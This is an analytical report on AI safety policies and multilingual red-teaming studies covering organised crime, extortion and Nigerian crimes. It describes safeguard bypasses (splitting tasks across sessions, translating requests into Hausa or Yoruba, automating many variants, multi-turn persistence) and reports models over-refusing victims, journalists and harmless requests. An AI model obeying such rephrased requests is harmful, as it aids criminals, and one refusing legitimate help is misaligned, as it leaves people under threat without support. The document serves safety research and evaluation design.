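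This argument works well for explicit requests but is weaker for administrative work. A payment table contains no threat, and a shift rota for lookouts may look like one for traffic wardens. A few training examples from people who have seen such records could help a model recognise them, and might also help it ask a sensible question before refusing, since a victims' association could keep almost the same payment table.

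Anthropic's ban on weapons covers missiles, drones and targeting software in detail, but the engineers in Yemen still got help by hiding what the code was for and splitting the work across sessions. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller pieces. A new clause on protection payments, however specific, would do little against this tactic, because the model doesn't see the context that shows what each piece is for. Account-level detection has a better chance, but investigators still need to know what a protection racket looks like.

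Adding local examples to safety tests seems more useful than naming more crimes in public policies, because the policies already give companies grounds to act, while the tests could show whether their models recognise the crimes.

### Journalists, searching families and people under threat

Narrower rules could also stop people trying to expose or survive these crimes. A reporter may need to translate a cartel's banner, work out the code in a recruitment video or reconstruct how a group collects money. A classifier that flags the group's name and a few slang terms could block these requests and still miss a recruiter who uses neither.

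The companies make different allowances for such work. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners, case by case, which is little help to a freelance reporter on a deadline. Anthropic exempts journalism from its surveillance rules unless the reporter uses Claude for a purpose those rules prohibit, such as tracking people without their consent by analysing their past movements or associations. It isn't clear whether the exemption would cover a reporter who maps a cartel commander's hideouts from public posts, since this is both journalism and tracking.

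Relatives of disappeared people face a similar difficulty. A mother in a group like Guerreros Buscadores might ask a model to combine her son's last known phone location with witness messages and the social media accounts of men seen with him. Google and Anthropic prohibit tracking people without their consent, and a missing person can't give it. The rule is justified because a cartel looking for an escaped recruit could send the same request and claim to be his mother. A model could still help a real mother organise a timeline, write to the prosecutor or prepare a public appeal without trying to locate anyone.

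Residents under threat often need advice quickly, and the policies also complicate that. If a civic group in Mexico built an extortion helpline on Claude, Anthropic would require a qualified person to review individual legal advice before the caller received it. OpenAI requires a licensed professional to be involved when an AI tool gives others tailored advice that needs a licence. These rules protect callers from dangerous mistakes, but a shop owner facing a deadline that night may not be able to wait for a lawyer. The helpline may then be able to give only general information, such as how to save the messages and whom to call, which Anthropic's requirement doesn't cover.

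The rules could also limit help for investigators. So many extortion complaints produce no result that a prosecutor's office might want a model to suggest which ones to investigate first. Anthropic bans the use of Claude to make or suggest decisions to investigate someone, although it may agree different terms with some government customers. OpenAI must review and approve law enforcement uses. The case for such limits is strong where police work with extortionists, because corrupt officers could use the same system to identify who had complained. But honest investigators also lose a tool that might help them spot the same telephone number in 50 reports.

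Readers can't tell from the policies how often a model wrongly refuses any of these people. Developers know that excessive refusal is a problem, and Stanford CRFM notes that Anthropic developed refusal tests for Claude 3 to assess its helpfulness. But those tests can have coverage gaps too. If they contain no questions from an extorted shopkeeper or a mother searching for her missing child, a developer could make a model stricter about cartels without noticing that it had stopped helping their victims.

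## Tests of AI models on local crimes in local languages

A test with local examples can show whether a model recognises a crime that its developer's policy covers only in broad terms. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) built such a test, HausaSafety, from 60 requests about crimes in Nigeria. Twenty concern financial crime, such as money laundering and the online fraud that Nigerians call "Yahoo-Yahoo". Fifteen concern violence, including how to make a "Dane gun", a locally made firearm. The rest cover election interference, manipulation on social media, and milder offences such as cheating in exams and tampering with utility meters.

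Native speakers of Hausa, one of the main languages of northern Nigeria, wrote the Hausa versions so that they would not read like machine translations. In late 2025, the researchers put every request to three leading models in both languages. Another model then judged whether each answer was safe, meaning that it was a refusal or was too general to act on. The shares of safe answers to direct requests were as follows:

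| Model | English | Hausa | Change | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 30.0% | −31.7 points | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7% | 33.3% | +6.7 points | 0.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 40.0% | 48.3% | +8.3 points | 0.9 |

Only GPT-5.1 did worse in Hausa. The pattern looked simpler in 2023, when, according to Said and Sani, researchers got harmful answers from GPT-4 in 79% of attempts by translating requests into languages with little training data.

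### How much could be chance

The standard error in the last column measures how much a result would typically vary if someone repeated the test with 60 new requests of the same kind. For a share *p* of *n* answers, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The standard error of a difference between two shares combines both of them. For GPT-5.1 it is

√(0.617 × 0.383/60 + 0.300 × 0.700/60) ≈ 0.086,

or 8.6 percentage points. The drop of 31.7 points is therefore about 3.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in 4,000 tests. Claude's rise of 8.3 points is less than one standard error, so it could easily be chance, and so could Gemini's.

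This calculation treats the English and Hausa answers as independent, although both sets respond to the same 60 requests. A paired test would count only the requests on which a model was safe in one language and unsafe in the other. GPT-5.1 gave 37 safe answers in English and 18 in Hausa, so at least 19 requests must have gone from safe in English to unsafe in Hausa. The drop is 4.4 standard errors if no requests went the other way, and 2.6 if as many did as the totals allow. Claude's five extra safe answers in Hausa remain weak evidence even in the most favourable case, in which only five answers changed, all from unsafe to safe. Five changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in 16.

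Said and Sani count 18 cases in the whole experiment in which GPT-5.1 was safe in English but unsafe in Hausa, although the totals above imply at least 19 among the direct requests alone. The discrepancy could be a counting error, and it is too small to explain the drop.

### Nigerian crimes or weak refusals

Said and Sani conclude that safety training built mainly on Western threat models leaves people elsewhere exposed to local crimes. GPT-5.1's drop in safe answers is evidence of a language gap and doesn't support this conclusion, because the crimes were the same in both languages. If safety training missed local crimes, models would also give unsafe answers in English, so the English results are a better test. Gemini gave safe answers to barely a quarter of the English requests.

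But Gemini may have scored low in English because it did not recognise Nigerian crimes, or because it refuses too little in general. HausaSafety cannot distinguish between these explanations because it has no matched set of questions about crimes that are not specific to Nigeria, such as a question about an ordinary home-made gun for every question about a Dane gun. Said and Sani write that requests about Dane guns and local forms of coercion got past the models more often than "generic violence queries", but they report no results for generic queries.

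The mixture of requests also makes the percentages hard to interpret. A model loses as many points for explaining how students cheat in a supervised exam as for explaining how to build a firearm, although its developer may have decided to allow answers about cheating. A score of 40% could therefore come from a model that refuses nearly all the dangerous requests and answers nearly all the mild ones, or from one that often answers both kinds.

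The automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made some errors. Its instructions were to mark an answer as unsafe even if it gave only part of the harmful information, provided that someone could complete it. Two human experts checked 270 answers from the whole experiment and agreed with its ratings on 234. It had marked 26 unsafe answers as safe and 10 safe answers as unsafe, so the real safety rates are probably a few points lower than the published ones.

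The judge also rated answers from a related model, Gemini 3 Pro, as safe more often than GPT-4o did (26% versus 18%, in a sample of 150 answers). The two judges agreed about Claude. These problems would produce GPT-5.1's drop only if the original judge made different mistakes in Hausa than in English, and Said and Sani report its accuracy only for the two languages combined.

### Four West African languages

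Gemini's results were very different in a smaller test from January 2026. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, but only about 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with roughly 2 million speakers. The requests concerned killing, poisons and other physical harm. These are more serious than many of the requests in HausaSafety, which may partly explain why the English refusal rate was so much higher.

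Each language had only 14 requests. By the same calculation as before, the drop is about 2.3 standard errors in Yoruba and about 3.7 in Igala, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. A bigger problem is that the requests differed in more than language. The English ones were blunt questions, while the others had a culturally familiar setting, such as folklore or local history. Faruna argues that language mattered more than the setting, but gives no refusal rates for English requests with a similar setting.

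The software that counted refusals looked mainly for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could record a polite refusal by Gemini in Yoruba as compliance. Faruna acknowledges this weakness, which would make the model look less safe in the languages where the test found a drop.

Faruna also defines a measure of the share of the English refusal rate that is lost in another language. For Igala, the formula gives 1 − 35/90, or 0.61, but the paper mistakenly reports 0.55, the difference between 90% and 35%. Fourteen requests are too few for either figure to be precise to two decimal places.

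### Models that didn't understand the question

A model can get a good safety score in a language it can't read, because a harmful answer requires some understanding of the request. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues measured this directly in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026). They wrote or adapted 400 requests with Nigerian details and gave them to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. The requests covered hate speech, harmful instructions, political manipulation and stereotypes about Nigerian groups.

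Two native speakers per language scored a sample of the answers, about 120 for each model in each language. They recorded whether each answer was harmful and, separately, whether the model had understood the request.

| Model | Harmful in English | Harmful in Pidgin | Harmful in Yoruba | Understood in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 12% | 6% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 23% | 41% | 72% |
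| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 48% | 25% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 46% | 11% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 28% | 1% | 8% |

Qwen3 understood only 8% of the requests in Yoruba and refused just 1%, so although it gave the fewest harmful answers of any model tested in the language, that doesn't show it is safe. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes repeated the request word for word. Aya 101 produced stock phrases unrelated to the request, even though its training data included Yoruba. Training a model on a language therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can use it.

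GPT-4o mini showed the clearest language gap. It understood most of the Yoruba requests, but its refusal rate fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba, and its share of harmful answers more than doubled. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly all of the Yoruba requests and still refused 55% of them.

Annotators judged that GPT-4o mini understood only half of the English requests, which is hard to believe. They may have counted some of its refusals as failures to understand. In Yoruba, more of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were harmful than showed understanding, perhaps because repeating a hateful request can itself count as harmful.

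The category most relevant to crime is harmful instructions, meaning help with dangerous or illegal acts. Across the six models, 27% of these requests got a harmful answer in English, and the same share did in Pidgin. The additional harmful answers in Pidgin therefore came from other categories. Stereotypes had the highest rate in Pidgin, at 44%. The overall Pidgin figures are not evidence that models help more with local crimes.

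The Hausa results for Claude and Gemini have the same comprehension problem. Said and Sani suggest that uncertainty about the language made the models more cautious, but their study didn't score comprehension, and its judge counted vague answers as safe, so a confused answer would have passed. If developers improved a model's Hausa without changing its safety training, answers that had been harmless nonsense could become useful instructions for a criminal.

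### Spanish and Portuguese

Models should have much less trouble understanding Spanish, since the internet contains so much Spanish text. For example, Claude understood the hacker who stole Mexican government records.

Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) compares answers to the same requests in Spanish, Catalan and English. The centre drew 500 requests from each of three existing collections and had its own open-weight model, Salamandra 7B, answer each request three times. It used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect harmful conversations, to judge the answers. Attacks on Salamandra succeeded about as often in Spanish as in English, or less often. Aya 23 8B, a model of similar size, was more vulnerable in Spanish than in English.

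Neither model had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether such training carries over from English to Spanish. Attacks on Salamandra succeeded roughly 40 to 60% of the time in every language, for both violent and non-violent crimes.

Most of the Spanish and Catalan requests were machine-translated. One collection contained Spanish requests written by people, but the centre's native speakers found these disappointing in quality. Llama Guard 3 had not been trained to moderate Catalan and labelled some harmful requests as safe, a mistake it made less often in Spanish. The centre had adapted a separate test of social bias to stereotypes found in Spain, but it did not similarly adapt the crimes in the safety test.

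*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on many variants of 200 English HarmBench requests, written in English and 59 other languages, including Brazilian Portuguese. Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers to 8.0% of the variants in English, 0.5% in Spanish and 2.9% in Portuguese. Olmo 3.1 32B was more likely to give harmful answers in Spanish (2.5%) and Portuguese (4.0%) than in English (0.2%). In Hausa, the rates were 11.0% for Llama and 21.8% for Olmo.

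Spanish and Portuguese therefore look much closer to English than Hausa does, at least for these models. This makes a large gap between English and ordinary Spanish less likely, although the study didn't include GPT, Claude or the commercial Gemini models. The figures for African languages may be too low. Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers to 16.0% of the Yoruba variants, but Anyanwu and colleagues found that the same model understood fewer than a third of their Yoruba requests.

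None of the 60 languages is indigenous to the Americas, so the study doesn't show how a model would respond in Quechua, Guaraní or Nahuatl. The list includes Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian, but not Burmese or Khmer, the main languages of Myanmar and Cambodia. It counts Spanish as a single language and doesn't distinguish Mexican usage from that of Colombia or Spain. A test in standard Spanish might never include *la maña*, a Mexican slang term for organised crime.

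None of these five studies has a category for organised crime, and none reports how models handle protection payments or recruitment by armed groups. The Spanish and Portuguese results show how models respond to translated prompts about crimes chosen for English-language tests.

### Local names in translated requests

Neuwinger and colleagues made the matched comparison that HausaSafety lacks, but they used local names rather than local crimes. They first remove the harmful details from an English request. For example, a request for a message encouraging students to bully a classmate becomes a template with blanks for the people addressed, the harmful activity and the victim. A model translates the template and then fills in the blanks.

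This is useful because a model with good safeguards often refuses to translate a harmful request, even for safety research, but will translate a sentence with blanks. Another model then checks that each result is still harmful, makes sense in the target language and keeps the original framing.

The blanks can hold generic words or names from a "cultural card", a list of local groups, places, events and sensitive subjects. In German, one generic version was a request for a message urging football fans to harass a referee, while the local version was a request for a message urging the Identitarian Movement, a far-right group, to harass naturalised citizens. A small Olmo model refused all five generic versions but complied with the local one.

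Despite these examples, local names made little difference on average. In a comparison across 12 languages with the rest of the wording held fixed, Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, gave harmful answers to 11.2% of generic requests and 13.1% of those with local names. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%. If models failed mainly because they didn't recognise local references, both should have given clearly more harmful answers to the requests with local names.

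Neuwinger and colleagues argue that local names still expose different failures, because the two versions caused a model to fail on the same request less than half the time. But when a model failed on only one version of a request, that version used local names about 45% of the time and generic words about 55% of the time. Two different sets of generic words would probably also produce different failures fairly often. The comparison doesn't include a second generic set, so it can't show how much of the difference is due to local names.

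Hausa is a possible exception. Seven of the eight models gave harmful answers more often when Hausa requests contained local names. The rate rose from 11.0% to 19.9% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 11.1% to 38.6% for the newer Apertus 1.5 8B. This is the best evidence in the study for Said and Sani's view of local content. But only about a quarter of the templates had blanks that a local name could sensibly fill, so these percentages compare different sets of requests. The generator also reworded the sentences around the names. Someone should repeat the Hausa comparison with the same requests and fixed wording.

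Changing the names in a template also leaves the underlying crime unchanged, so the method can't test for crimes that the original templates omit. A bullying template can be filled in with students, football fans or a political movement, but it can't be turned into a list of shops that owe a weekly *vacuna* (extortion payment).

### Safety training in 44 languages

The same templates can supply training data. Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 2,500 harmful English requests from another collection, WildGuardMix, into about 1.8 million harmful and harmless requests in 44 languages. They kept everything derived from 500 of the original requests for testing. They also used the 60-language HarmBench set only for testing, so a model couldn't do well on it by memorising the training examples.

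The harmless requests come from filling the same blanks with innocent words, to keep a model from learning that a certain sentence pattern always calls for a refusal. In the first stage of training, the model learns from examples that pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with useful answers. In the next stage, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers to the same request. The better answer is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful reply if it is harmless.

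The researchers trained four small open models this way. The table shows each model's scores before training and after both stages. The first two columns of results are averages over the HarmBench test languages.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
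| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |

After both stages, every model gave fewer harmful answers. Apertus 8B, Llama and Olmo improved mostly in the first stage, while Apertus 1.5's rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 2.3% to 3.0%, before falling in the second. The first stage also made every model except Apertus 1.5 refuse more harmless requests. Llama's refusal rate for these requests tripled to 14.1%, and Olmo's rose to 28.4%. The second stage, which compared better and worse answers, returned Llama's rate almost to its starting level, but Olmo still refused one harmless request in five. Both Apertus models ended up refusing fewer harmless requests than at the start.

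On OR-Bench, a separate test of requests that sound harmful but mostly aren't, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Some of the new refusals may be correct, because the researchers' judge model rated about a fifth of those requests as harmful. Some of the researchers' own "harmless" requests may be harmful too. Human reviewers with experience in AI safety accepted 91% of the "harmful" labels they checked but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. When they rejected a "harmless" label, it was often because a softened or fictional version of a request still seemed harmful to them.

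The loss of maths ability would deter many developers. All four models solved fewer school maths problems after training, and Llama's score fell by more than 15 points. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general training data they mixed in was not good enough and that the first stage changed the models too much. A company might reduce the loss by including the safety examples in its normal training, but the experiments didn't test this.

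Gains were nearly as large in the 16 languages that the researchers left out of the training data, including Hausa, as in the 44 they included. This suggests that developers may not need examples in every language, which is encouraging for languages such as Quechua. But a model has to understand a language before its safety training can help there, and the study didn't measure comprehension.

Models generated the data and did nearly all the judging. Two other models judged a sample of the answers and agreed only moderately with the main judge about which were harmful, but their judgments also showed large reductions in harmful answers after training. The human reviewers covered 11 languages, all European except Chinese. Nobody in that study checked whether the Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, Hausa or Yoruba requests sounded natural or made cultural sense.

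The column on harmless requests matters as much as the column on harmful requests for someone under threat from an armed group. A model that refuses one harmless request in five could easily refuse to help a shopkeeper who pastes in an extortion message and asks what to do. The harmless examples in the training data are ordinary requests with innocent details, so they don't show whether the model can tell a victim from an extortionist when both use the same words.

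### Persistent users

An average refusal rate also understates a criminal's chance of getting a harmful answer by trying many translations of a request. Neuwinger and colleagues tested roughly 870 translated variants of each HarmBench request. Llama 3.3 70B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Apertus 70B each gave a harmful answer to at least one variant of every request, including those they had refused in English. Qwen3.5 27B gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of the variants, but these covered 42.5% of the requests. Few criminals would try hundreds of versions by hand, but they could use a program to do it.

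All five studies tested single requests, but most people who want something from a chatbot reply when it refuses, as the hacker in Mexico did. Anyanwu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models were about 71% more vulnerable after five turns of an English conversation than after the first. Combining a long conversation with another language raised the figure to as much as 195%. Even with safety training in more languages, a model that refuses a harmful request at first might still answer it by the fifth attempt.

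### What a test of extortion would need

A useful test for Mexico would compare *cobro de piso* (demands for protection payments) with a crime that developers know well, such as blackmail over stolen emails. Researchers would write equally severe requests about both crimes and give them to a model in English and Mexican Spanish. Worse performance on *cobro de piso* in both languages would point to a coverage gap, while worse performance in Spanish on both crimes would point to a language gap.

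The test would also have to be larger than HausaSafety. With 60 requests, the standard error of a difference between two languages is about nine points, so researchers would usually miss a real difference of ten points. They would need nearly 400 requests in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or fewer if they analysed the answers in pairs. A test of this size is feasible, since Anyanwu and colleagues assembled 400 requests, including 172 adapted from existing collections. However, their published results are based on a 30% sample of the answers.

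People who have seen the records of an extortion racket would have to help write the test requests. Each harmful request would need a legitimate counterpart, such as a victims' association's request for a table of payments. Native speakers would score whether the model interpreted each request correctly, whether it helped with the harmful ones and whether it refused the legitimate ones.

Even this test couldn't cover context gaps, as when an armed group's advertisement for ranch guards looks harmless. Testing whether a company can catch the recruiter would require simulated accounts with weeks of activity, and the company would have to agree to run its detection systems on them.
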